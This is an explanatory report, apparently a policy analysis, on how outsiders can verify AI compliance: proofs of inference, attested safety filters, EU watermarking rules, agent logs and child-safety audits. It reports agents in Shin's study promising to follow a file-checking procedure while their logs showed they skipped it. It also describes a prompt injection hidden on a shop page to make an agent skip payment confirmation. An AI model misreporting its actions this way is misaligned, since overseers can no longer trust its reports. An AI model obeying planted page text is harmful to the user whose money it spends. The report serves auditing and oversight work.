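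The figures improved greatly in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, open-source software that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes another system and compares it with FlashProve. FlashProve handles Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses 16 billion of them for each token.

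| System | Parameters | Proving time | Do the weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | 3.5 million | 7.8 seconds per image | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 16 billion in use | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times ordinary computation, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Each proof is about 19 megabytes. Making the initial commitment takes 39 minutes on one GPU, and checking a proof takes 17 seconds on a home computer, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Sable's proofs gradually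 leak information about the weights and would reveal them after about 19,000 proofs, so for now it suits only open-weight models.

FlashProve is fast, but Solberg explains that by default a proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next token. That is a weak guarantee for a chatbot's 300-word reply. It could be nearly enough for a filter that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", although somebody would first have to adapt the software to such a filter.

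Proving only the filter would also be cheaper than proving the chatbot. If Sable's proving time and cost fall in proportion to model size, a proof for a filter with 8 billion parameters would take roughly 23 seconds and cost roughly 1.6 cents for 4,096 tokens. An app with a million such requests a day would still pay about $16,000 daily, which a small company can't afford.

The company could instead prove a random sample of its answers. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a scheme in which the company commits to all its answers but proves only a fraction of them. For their smallest model, proving one answer in a hundred cut the average proving time from 594 milliseconds to under 6. For the app, an auditor could pick 1,000 of each day's million replies, at a cost of about $16 a day. If one reply in a thousand went out against the filter's decision, she would have a 63% chance of finding at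 least one violation on the first day and about a 99.9% chance within a week. The company has to commit to the replies before she picks. Otherwise it could skip the filter until she made her request, then run it only on replies that would pass.

### Proving a stand-in

FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so they don't prove the calculation that AI companies normally run. They do this because a proof needs exact rules. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and their results can change slightly with the hardware settings or the number of requests processed together.

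The whole-number replacement behaves a little differently from the original model. Solberg found that Sable's version of one 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86% of positions. On two other models, though, accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. For a crisis filter, the auditor should test the replacement, because it could fail to show a crisis line for a message near the filter's threshold when the original would show one.

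Song considers the difference a fundamental problem, since a company that keeps serving its ordinary model will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer. *FlashProve-Next* instead checks random pieces of the ordinary calculation and allows for rounding errors. Its default settings could let a company replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without detection. That may be acceptable to a customer who worries about paying for an expensive model and getting a cheap one, but it's a poor fit for a rule against encouraging self-harm, which a company could break in one sentence. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth requires nearly seven times as much computation for the proof, and a company could still insert such a sentence undetected.

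### Filters in secure hardware

The closest existing match to the crisis filter uses hardware. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran an agent and a safety filter inside a secure part of Amazon's cloud. The filter's code is public, so anyone can compute the expected measurement from it and compare that with the attestation. The agent's instructions stay private.

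Filtering and generating replies took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Each attestation added about a tenth of a second, and checking one took five milliseconds. The researchers tried to cheat by changing a line of the filter, a byte of the attestation or the final reply, and the check detected all 210 attempts. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent because the secure area needs much more memory. That is 18.5 times as much, but a small app company could afford the total of about $140 a month.

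*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same idea to the audit itself. The auditor and the company load the model, the test questions and the grading code into secure hardware, which runs the test and signs the result. A public registry lists the result, and users can later check that they are talking to the audited model. The company doesn't see the questions and the auditor doesn't see the weights. The prototype used Meta's Llama 3.1.

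### What the evidence leaves open

A valid attestation shows that a filter ran, but the filter may still be bad. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, an open-weight filter from Meta, which caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. The unsafe content it missed would still have passed with a valid attestation. The researchers warn developers against advertising attestations as proof of safety.

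The hardware also didn't cover Llama Guard itself. The secure area contained the program that called Llama Guard through an API, but the model ran at an outside company. The attestation can show that the program sent the message to the right address, but not that the company ran the genuine Llama Guard, which is a realistic worry given what Gao and colleagues found at commercial hosts. Song notes a similar limit for proofs about a chatbot, which don't cover an external classifier unless the provider commits to that classifier separately.

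A dishonest company can also work around a filter that runs correctly. Because the company has its own copy of the filter, it can search for wording that passes but still encourages a user to keep spending money. Or it can give the filter false information. If the crisis filter applies stricter rules to children, and the company's server labels the fifteen-year-old as an adult, the evidence will correctly show that the adult rules ran.

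Another weakness is what Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. Their proofs concern the files the company committed to, so the company could give the auditor valid proofs while running something else for customers. Attaching evidence to every answer closes this gap only if somebody notices when the evidence is missing. The girl's phone could check automatically, but the app on it belongs to the company being checked. An operating-system maker, a browser extension or an inspector with undercover accounts would be a better checker.

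Finally, someone has to decide what the filter must catch to satisfy the law. A filter trained to find talk of self-harm would let through a chatbot's statement that it gets lonely when the girl leaves, which Adam's Law very likely covers. No proof can detect this mistake, because the filter did exactly what its designers intended. The filter also doesn't check other duties, such as the one-hour limit and the parental controls.

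### The case for a narrow guarantee

Supporters can accept all of this and still argue that the guarantee is worth having. An ordinary audit describes the filter the auditor saw, which the company can replace the next day. With a commitment, any change to the filter breaks the match with the audit report, so the company can't quietly swap filters and keep using the old result. It also can't run a stricter filter for an inspector's account, because the replies sent to her and to everyone else have to match the same hash.

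This argument is strong, particularly because requiring evidence with every reply makes the inspector's job easier. She might need hundreds or thousands of graded conversations to detect the stricter filter by comparing replies, but with this requirement she only needs to check whether the evidence is valid. If 1% of ordinary users' replies lack valid evidence, a sample of 300 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one. Two inspectors also won't disagree about whether a signature is valid.

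The guarantee covers only what the company commits to. The company could keep the filter fixed and still give the inspector's account gentler hidden instructions or a better model, unless the commitment also covers the instructions and the model.

Locking the audited system in place also makes urgent updates harder. If the company learns that teenagers are using a new slang word for suicide, updating the filter invalidates the audit. A sensible scheme would allow urgent changes under a new, public commitment and give the auditor a few days to review them. The company couldn't hide the change, and the updated filter could start protecting children before the review was finished.

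### Who would run it, and would a law accept it?

The operator would have to generate the evidence, an auditor would have to vouch for the filter, and somebody independent would have to keep the list of approved hashes. A small operator can run its own filter in secure hardware, as Jin and colleagues did with an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through the API. But if it rents the model, only the supplier can prove anything about the model's internals. FlashProve's published results are for one of Meta's open-weight models, not for Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, describes the FlashProve release as "intermediate progress".

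Commercial suppliers are starting to appear. A start-up called Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million, claiming to have made zero-knowledge proofs of language models practical. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company's benchmarks were early results on a single GPU, were limited to 16,000 tokens, and used whole-number approximations of the model's main calculations.

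Godinot and colleagues observe that cryptographic audits usually need the provider's active cooperation. Companies with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer it, so a regulator would need the power to demand it. Article 50 and the chatbot laws in California, New York and Connecticut don't appear to require a proof or attestation of which code ran, or to specify how much weight a regulator should give one. The closest provision is in California's proposed regulations, which include cryptographic age checks as an option. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could one day help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

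An operator could still use such evidence under existing law. If the law requires "reasonable measures", a record showing that an audited filter checked every reply would help rebut a claim of carelessness, though the other side could argue that the filter was too weak. Scaramuzza and colleagues likewise treat proofs as one input to an auditor's decision, alongside checks that the proved statement matches what the regulation covers.

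California's duty to report the yearly number of crisis referrals might be a good place to start. An operator could cryptographically commit to its logs and prove the count without showing an inspector any conversations. The inspector would still need to know that the logs are complete, so she could ask for proof that they include the referrals her undercover accounts received.

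## Can outsiders check that AI-generated content is marked?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI output to carry a machine-readable mark showing that it is artificial. The requirement has applied to new systems since August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, after a four-month grace period. No chatbot law yet requires companies to attach proof that their safety filter ran.

In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says that providers must both mark AI-generated content and make a way of detecting the mark available. An inspector can already check much of this herself for images, but for text she depends on the company because detecting the mark requires a secret key.

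### How a text watermark works

Google and Anthropic both use versions of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. It adds nothing to the text. Instead it uses small choices that a model makes anyway, such as whether the soup is "hot" or "warm". In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The model works out how likely each possible next token is, as it would without a watermark.
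2. The software draws two candidates at random, according to those probabilities.
3. A secret key and the preceding tokens together assign each candidate a 0 or a 1. To anyone without the key, these numbers look like coin flips.
4. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0. The software settles ties at random.
5. Later, a detector with the same key recomputes the numbers for the whole text. In ordinary writing about half of them are 1s, and in watermarked text the share is higher.

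The numbers depend on the preceding words, so the key makes "hot" more likely in one sentence and "warm" more likely in another. The model's overall word choice therefore stays the same. The real system can draw more candidates and run several rounds.

The strength of the mark depends on how much choice the model had. Let *d* be the chance that the two candidates are different tokens. If they differ, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, since it has a 0 only when both do. If they are the same, the key has nothing to choose between, and the winner has a 1 half the time. The expected share of 1s is therefore

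1/2 + *d*/4.

Suppose the candidates differ half the time in an essay but only one time in twenty in a computer program, where most tokens have to be exactly right. The share of 1s is 62.5% in the essay and 51.25% in the program. It takes about 144 tokens for the essay's share to be three standard deviations above chance, and about 14,400 for the program's. A one-line answer is too short in either case, because over ten tokens luck alone typically moves the share by 16 percentage points.

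Editing also weakens the mark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) cites earlier research that found light edits leave a watermark largely intact, paraphrasing with a second model greatly weakens it, and translation removes it.

### Signed labels on images

Images and other files can carry a label that anyone can read. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for these labels. An image generator that follows the standard records where the picture came from and whether AI was involved, ties that record to the file cryptographically, and signs it. Free software can then read the record and detect tampering.

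An inspector can generate a few pictures, download them directly from the product, and see within minutes whether they carry the label.

Checking for a label works much less well on a picture that an outsider finds online. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the label, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An unlabelled picture may come from a camera, from a generator that breaks the law, or from a compliant generator whose label was removed by a screenshot.

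Providers can also hide a watermark in the image itself, by slightly altering the pixels or by starting generation from random noise that contains a pattern. These watermarks are harder to lose, but outsiders need the right detector to check for them. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, note that Meta said it used an invisible watermark but hadn't shared the model needed to detect it.

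### What the signatories promised

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns the legal duty into specific steps. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November the Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney and Stability AI, two well-known makers of image generators, were not on the list.

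Signatories generally commit to putting both a signed label and an invisible watermark on images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, so that one may survive if the other is lost. Plain text can't carry a label, so a watermark is enough. The code requires one in text longer than 200 tokens, and very short text needs no mark.

Signatories also have to offer a detector, normally for free. They may restrict a text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, while it remains less reliable. On request, the detector has to supply a signed result with a timestamp and a hash of the content. An inspector could use this to show a court exactly what she tested.

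Signing the code has legal value because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. Signatories can rely on it to show compliance, although under the code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, a company that doesn't sign has to justify its own methods and may get more requests for information.

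### How many companies do it?

Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% and adequate visible labelling of deepfakes in only 8%. The rules would not apply for more than a year, so these figures are a baseline and don't measure violations.

In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported 243 tests of the tools that AI companies provide for recognising their own content. Seven providers appeared to have no public detector. Among the rest, only one company's tool recognised all the images that its own generator had made.

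Under EU law, it was probably too early for Indicator to describe the missing tools as apparent violations, because systems launched before August still had until December to comply. The failed detections are more troubling because an outsider who uploads an AI image and gets a negative result can't tell whether the generator left out the mark, the mark was damaged, or the detector missed it.

The two largest known deployments of text watermarking are at Google and Anthropic. Google has watermarked text in its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic announced in August that all its new models would watermark text worldwide and that users would not be able to switch this off. OpenAI has signed the code, but MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company hadn't announced what it would use. OpenAI had built a text watermark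 years earlier but decided not to release it. Among its reasons were that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations at scale, and that the burden would fall more heavily on people who write in a second language with AI help.

Anthropic has also added watermarks to older models, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks. On six of them, the mark may be unreliable if a developer using the API changes the randomness settings. A small company that builds a companion app on one of these six models could therefore send out unmarked text unintentionally. The Commission's guidelines let such a company rely on its supplier's watermark, but the company remains responsible for showing that its own product complies.

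Few outsiders can check whether AI-generated text is marked. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to regulators, journalists, researchers and other eligible groups, and to some business customers. Its free public checker handles only files. Opace, a marketing agency, found on 30 October that Google's public checker accepted images, video and audio but not text.

### Which claims can outsiders test?

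Anthropic's announcement caused an uproar. Users argued that the watermark would damage generated code and that it secretly identified them. They also made the contradictory claims that anyone could remove it and that nobody could escape it. A tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than 10,000 stars on the software site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

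Nemecek and colleagues sort the claims on both sides by what it would take to settle them. They distinguish the published method, which anyone can run on an open-weight model, from the products, whose settings are secret.

| Claim | Can outsiders settle it? |
|---|---|
| The watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | Yes, by inspecting Claude's output |
| It doesn't reduce quality | For the method, yes. For Claude, only with matching outputs produced with and without it |
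| It survives light editing | For the method, yes. For Claude, only with access to a detector that gives a score |
| It can't identify a user | No. Someone independent would have to audit the keys |

The first claim is the only one that outsiders can fully check on the product itself, and it holds.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the watermark can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat. This claim is the hardest to check, because no outside test could tell whether Anthropic uses the same key for everyone or a different key for each customer. With a shared key, a match shows only that Claude was probably involved, but with separate keys Anthropic could identify the customer by trying each key in turn. The published method supports the claim, since it embeds nothing about the user, but only an audit of the keys could confirm it. Nemecek and colleagues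 point out that no accredited body exists to carry out such an audit.

### Measurements on two open-weight models

To test the quality claim for the method, Nemecek and colleagues ran SynthID-Text on Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, giving each model 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems. For each prompt, they generated one answer with the watermark, one without it, and a second unwatermarked answer from a different random seed (the number that starts the random choices). Comparing the two unwatermarked answers shows how much ordinary runs differ. They repeated this process ten times for the programming problems.

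On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the seed. In a blind comparison, another language model preferred the watermarked answers 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, counting ties as half.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Correct programs with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
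| Watermarked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Detection score for full-length prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Detection score for full-length code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The detection rates assume a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. The detection score is the chance that a random marked text looks more watermarked than a random unmarked one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

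This method did little harm to code, though users had worried that it would. Llama's loss of about three points appears to be real, but Gemma had no measurable loss. The bigger problem is that the watermark is nearly undetectable in code. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without it.

Nemecek and colleagues treat this as a gap in compliance because they hold that code falls under the same duty as everything else. But the Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty, including comments that form an integral part of it, because its purpose is to run on a computer. The weak result on short prose matters more for the law. At 200 tokens, the length above which the code of practice explicitly requires a watermark, the detector missed 61% of marked answers.

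Google's and Anthropic's detectors may well do better than the researchers' did. The researchers scored texts by a simple average, while Google has also released a trained detector, and both models they tested are small and old. Nobody outside the two companies can measure the difference without their help.

### Checking a provider and checking a stranger's text

An inspector could check whether a provider has turned on its watermark even with a detector that misses most short texts. She generates the texts herself, so she knows where they came from. If the watermark works as it did on the two open-weight models, the chance that the detector misses all of ten independent 200-token texts is under 1%. She should also test texts that she wrote herself and texts from other companies' models, because a detector that flagged everything would otherwise appear to work perfectly.

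A teacher or fact-checker has a much harder job. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 homework answers of 200 tokens each, and students used the watermarked model for 100 of them. The same detector would catch 39 of those 100 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so nearly one in five flagged answers would come from a student who hadn't used the model.

A correct detection can also mislead. Anthropic says a match doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Claude's translations carry the watermark too, because Claude chooses every word, so an article that a journalist wrote herself and had Claude translate could test positive. The Commission's guidelines exempt translations from the marking duty.

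The number of separate detectors makes this worse. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, notes that checkers currently have to try each provider's system in turn. If a fact-checker ran a human-written article through 100 independent detectors, each with a 1% false alarm rate, she would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. One permitted solution is a shared way to query many detectors at once, which would save time but would not reduce the risk of a false match unless each detector became much stricter. Another is a public signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use.

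Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release detectors that give a score instead of a yes or no, so that outsiders can measure how quickly editing weakens the mark. But someone who wants to remove a watermark could keep editing until the score fell far enough. The code of practice recognises that uncontrolled access can weaken the marking, and encourages limits on how often people can query a detector. Giving scores only to vetted researchers seems a sensible compromise, though ordinary readers, whom the duty is supposed to help, would still have no way to check a text.

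### Four requirements without numbers

Article 50 requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues argued in *Transparency as Architecture* (March 2026) that none of these words had an operational definition, so a provider couldn't tell from the law whether a given watermark complied.

The Commission has since defined all four, but without numbers. Reliability, for example, is the ability to accurately distinguish a system's output from other content under normal conditions. Signatories to the code of practice commit to measuring error rates and keeping them low, but the code sets no maximum. It also has no numerical measure for effectiveness, which depends instead on whether people can access and understand the detector's results. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may test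 themselves against their own.

Robustness is especially hard to enforce for text. The code says marking should withstand ordinary changes, including paraphrasing and repeated translation, as far as technically feasible. Existing text watermarks don't survive translation, so a provider whose mark disappears can plausibly say that nothing better is available, and an inspector would have trouble proving otherwise.

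There is a good case for setting the standards later. If lawmakers had written a required detection rate into the act in 2024, they would have been guessing, and providers might have had to keep using whatever method met it. Signed labels already have a working standard. The code's signatories must adopt new interoperability standards as they appear, and the European Commission plans to review the code at least every two years. The Commission can also make common rules binding if the code proves inadequate.

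That explains why the statute contains no pass mark, but not why providers can still choose how to measure themselves. In the experiment on Gemma, the same watermark and detection method gave a detection rate of 39% or 59% depending only on the length of the text, so a company that chooses its own test can largely determine its score. Regulators could standardize the test before they agree on a pass mark. They could ask every provider to report the share of its 200-token answers that its detector catches at a 1% false alarm rate, broken down by language, and have an independent laboratory repeat the measurement.

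## How are rules checked when an AI agent deals with other software?

Article 50's marking rule is unusual because a program can check it. Most other rules at the interface were written for a person who is reading the screen and will see the AI notice or call the crisis line. When an agent visits an online shop, a person may never see the page.

Unlike a chatbot, which mostly does harm through what people read and then do, an agent can do harm directly, for example by spending money or deleting files. An EU inquiry already concerns agents that broke into outside organisations. A polite and accurate transcript is therefore weak evidence that an agent followed the rules.

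A single task can also cross several companies' systems. Suppose a man tells a shopping agent to buy a blue raincoat for at most $60 and to ask him before paying. The agent's operator runs the software, another company supplies the model, the shop takes the order and a card company moves the money. An $85 raincoat arrives, the shop won't take it back, and the man says nobody asked him before paying.

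### Who is visiting the shop?

Websites identify visiting software partly by its user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser, but any program can send any string. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. Six used strings like Chrome's and home or local internet addresses, which makes their traffic look like a person's. Seven had a stable published string and published addresses, so a website can check whether a visitor with that string comes from one of those addresses. This check doesn't work for an agent on the user's own computer, because the agent shares the user's address.

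A cryptographic signature is harder to fake. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 that signed its requests, using an internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures:

1. OpenAI publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign parts of each request, such as the website's address and the time.
3. The website checks the signature with the published key. A signature copied from one request won't fit a different one.

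When OpenAI's agent sends an order to a shop, a valid signature shows that the request came from someone with OpenAI's secret key, but not that the customer wanted an $85 raincoat. An unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent that hasn't declared itself. Signatures help honest agents prove who they are, but the shop still needs other ways to detect agents that don't sign. In a more ambitious scheme, the customer would sign the permission itself (one raincoat, at most $60, today), so the shop could refuse the $85 order.

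An inspector can test identification by setting up a website, sending an agent there and reading the requests that arrive. This needs few trials, because ordinary software usually adds the identifying string and signature, and the model doesn't control them. But an operator could still make its agent identify itself only on some sites.

### Permissions and confirmations

An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "search", "open page" or "pay". The operator can withhold a tool or limit it. If the payment tool rejects any payment over $60, the agent can't use it to buy an $85 raincoat, whatever the model outputs. An inspector can read the limit in the settings and test it by attempting a larger payment, which is much quicker than estimating a failure rate from thousands of conversations.

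Permissions work less well for agents that operate a web browser. Such an agent has a general tool for clicking, so permission to click on links usually also allows it to click "Buy now". The operator then needs software that recognises a payment page, and that software can make mistakes.

Operators also differ in when they ask the user. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent required approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carried on by itself once it had a task. When an agent does ask, what the approval proves depends on what the screen showed. If it said "Continue?", the user's click doesn't show that they accepted the price. The operator should record the item, seller and price that the user saw.

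To test all this, an inspector could set up her own online shop. She could list a raincoat at $58, raise the price to $85 at checkout and see whether the agent stops. She could also hide a sentence on the page telling the agent to skip the confirmation. This is a prompt injection, an attack that works if the agent treats text on the page as an instruction. The index found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of five browser agents. As with chatbots, a few dozen purchases without a problem can't rule out a rare failure. She should also make some purchases at well-known shops, where the agent may behave differently.

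### What each log proves about the raincoat

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The man's chat history | His instructions and the agent's replies | What the agent did at the shop |
| Operator's log of tool calls | Each action in order, including any request for approval | Whether the log is complete, and who pressed "approve" |
| Model supplier's log | What the model received and which action it proposed | Whether the operator's software carried out the action |
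| Shop's log | Account, order, price and time | What the man authorised, and whether a person or an undeclared agent clicked |
| Card company's log | Amount, shop and time | Usually the item, and whether the agent asked first |

The operator's log is the most useful one. If it is complete and contains a payment but no earlier request for approval, the agent broke the man's instruction. If it contains an approval, the man can object that the operator controls the log and could have added the line afterwards. The shop can't settle this dispute, because the approval passed only between the man and the operator. If the card company had asked him to approve $85 on his phone, it would have evidence of his answer, and it doesn't run the agent.

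The shop's log is still a good way to find entries missing from the operator's log, because every order at the shop should have a matching payment there. An inspector can also make purchases herself and check that they appear in the operator's log, just as she can check a chatbot's records for her undercover conversations. Matching by order number is safer than matching by time, since an approval and a payment may be two seconds apart and the two companies' clocks may differ by more than that.

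The evidence is split differently when the agent runs on the user's computer. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Comet takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity could keep the screenshots and instructions, while the shop has only the requests from the customer's computer. An inspector would need both sets of records to reconstruct the purchase.

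These comparisons are possible only if someone kept the records. Vadlamani and colleagues say an audit should examine logging systems, among other things. The index found that 10 of the 30 agents show users a detailed trace of their actions, and 12 provide no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. Some operators may keep fuller logs than they show users.

### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

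The man could ask the agent whether it got his approval. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested how closely agents' statements about their methods match what they do. In the main experiment, six models from 2024 and 2025 had to check 50 files. They could open each file individually, as an auditor might require, or use a tool that processed many at once. Shin compared the models' statements with the log of their tool calls. The whole study covered 2,031 sessions and included several other tasks.

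With the default prompt, no model read any file individually in any of 60 sessions, although the output in at least 90% of them included a promise to follow the procedure. All ten Claude Sonnet 4 sessions included this promise.

An explicit ban on batch reading helped some models much more than others. With the ban, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini read every file individually, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small read at least 90% of files that way, Llama 3.3 read 10%, and GPT-4o read none. In another experiment, Shin removed the batch tool from three models, and average compliance rose from 0% to 75%. That supports using permissions where possible instead of relying on instructions, though Llama's compliance reached only 24%.

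Compliance also varied by task. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when asked to, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. The masking task had no batch tool, so the availability of a shortcut can't fully explain the failures. Shin argues that training rewards text that looks helpful, regardless of how the model produced it. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

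Nine raters who saw only the text, not the logs, judged 29 items. The model had followed the procedure in 15 of them, but the majority recognised none of those 15. Simple rules applied to the logs were right at least 95% of the time. Shin also mentions a trained classifier that reached 98.3% on 288 sessions, but calls this a preliminary result from separate work.

The study has important limits, including a single author, non-expert raters and old models. The paper gives the default wording as "check these files", which doesn't clearly forbid a batch tool, so the 0% result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The runs with an explicit ban are a fairer test, and four of the six models did well in them.

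Shin also offers a proof that nobody can detect the gap from text alone. But the proof assumes that any part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict is independent of the text, which is close to assuming the conclusion. In practice, an agent's report can reveal the gap, for example by missing an error that careful reading would have caught.

Even so, the models' statements often did not match the logs, which came from the software that carried out the actions. If the shopping agent writes "You approved this purchase", an inspector should look for the approval in the log before believing it.

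### What companies publish about their agents

The index is the most recent broad survey of these practices. It covers agents available by the end of 2025.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Published stable identifiers | 7 |
| Signed requests | 1 |
| Safety evaluation document about the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented third-party safety testing | 3 |
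| No documented guardrails | 9 |

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing public in 135 of 240 cases. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments.

These findings cover only documents because the researchers didn't test how the agents behave. An agent might identify itself without a published disclosure policy, or fail to follow a good one. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* reports that 80% of agents don't properly identify themselves and that 80% of websites don't verify them. DataDome sells bot detection, so it benefits if websites worry about this.

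### Amazon and the undeclared shoppers

Amazon's public dispute with Perplexity began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Amazon objected that Perplexity's Comet shopped in customers' accounts without identifying itself as an agent. In March 2026, Amazon won a court order keeping Comet's assistant out of those accounts.

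A federal appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. The main US hacking law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that Comet's assistant is a tool and that the customer using it is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the agent (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, MediaPost, 2026).

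Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint saying that logs from Perplexity's own servers were inconsistent with something Perplexity had told the appeals court. The court had ruled on the record before it, which included an account of how data moved between the customer, Perplexity and Amazon, so logs that disproved a key part of that account could matter a great deal.

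Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. The block suggests that a shop can sometimes recognise an undeclared agent. But Amazon can't tell from its own logs how Meta stores passwords, so checking this requires access to Meta's systems.

Amazon says shopping agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. Asking agents to operate openly is reasonable, since a shop that can't tell agents from people will have trouble investigating a disputed order. An unlimited right to refuse agents is harder to accept. Amazon runs its own shopping assistant, and a shop that can identify rival agents can also block them, which gives those agents a reason to hide. A law could require agents to identify themselves and limit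 the grounds on which a large shop may refuse them.

### Duties written for human readers

The AI Act covers most agents, but the notice it requires is for people. If the raincoat agent emails a shop assistant to ask for a refund, the assistant should be told that an AI wrote the message. If the agent fills in an order form that only software reads, there is nobody to inform, so Article 50 probably doesn't require Comet to declare itself to Amazon's server. The marking duty could cover a long product review that the agent writes, but it doesn't help a shop identify who clicked "Buy now".

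The companion chatbot laws bind the chatbot's operator even when a user reaches the chatbot through an assistant. Some of their protections would still work in that case. For example, the app can count the minutes toward the one-hour limit in Adam's Law if it knows that the account belongs to a child. The recurring AI notice is less reliable, because the assistant may not pass it on to the child even if the app logs it as displayed. A rule written for agents could require the app to send the notice in a standard machine-readable form and the assistant to pass it on. An inspector could then look for the notice in the data the app sends and listen for it from the assistant.

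## What does a mandatory independent audit establish?

Adam's Law requires large operators of companion chatbots to undergo an independent child safety audit, which it defines as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that an operator needs in order to comply. An internal control is a company's routine for making sure something happens, such as having a second engineer approve every change to the crisis filter.

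The audit therefore mainly examines the company. An auditor could do everything the statute requires and still not notice that a chatbot regularly fails children in conversation.

### What the auditor has to examine

An operator's first audit is due by 1 January 2029 or before it first releases a companion chatbot, whichever is later. After that, the operator needs an audit every two years. It also needs one before releasing a major update, but only if its own risk assessment shows that the update increases the risk to children. This gives the operator an incentive to conclude that the update doesn't increase the risk. One audit can cover several comparable chatbots.

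The auditor reports whether the operator has policies for meeting each of the law's requirements and whether it followed them. According to the text on GovBuddy, the report must describe the operator's precautions and the tests behind them, explain any material deviations from the law, and assess the internal controls in detail. The operator must give the auditor "all documentation reasonably necessary" for this, but it can require the auditor to read the documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

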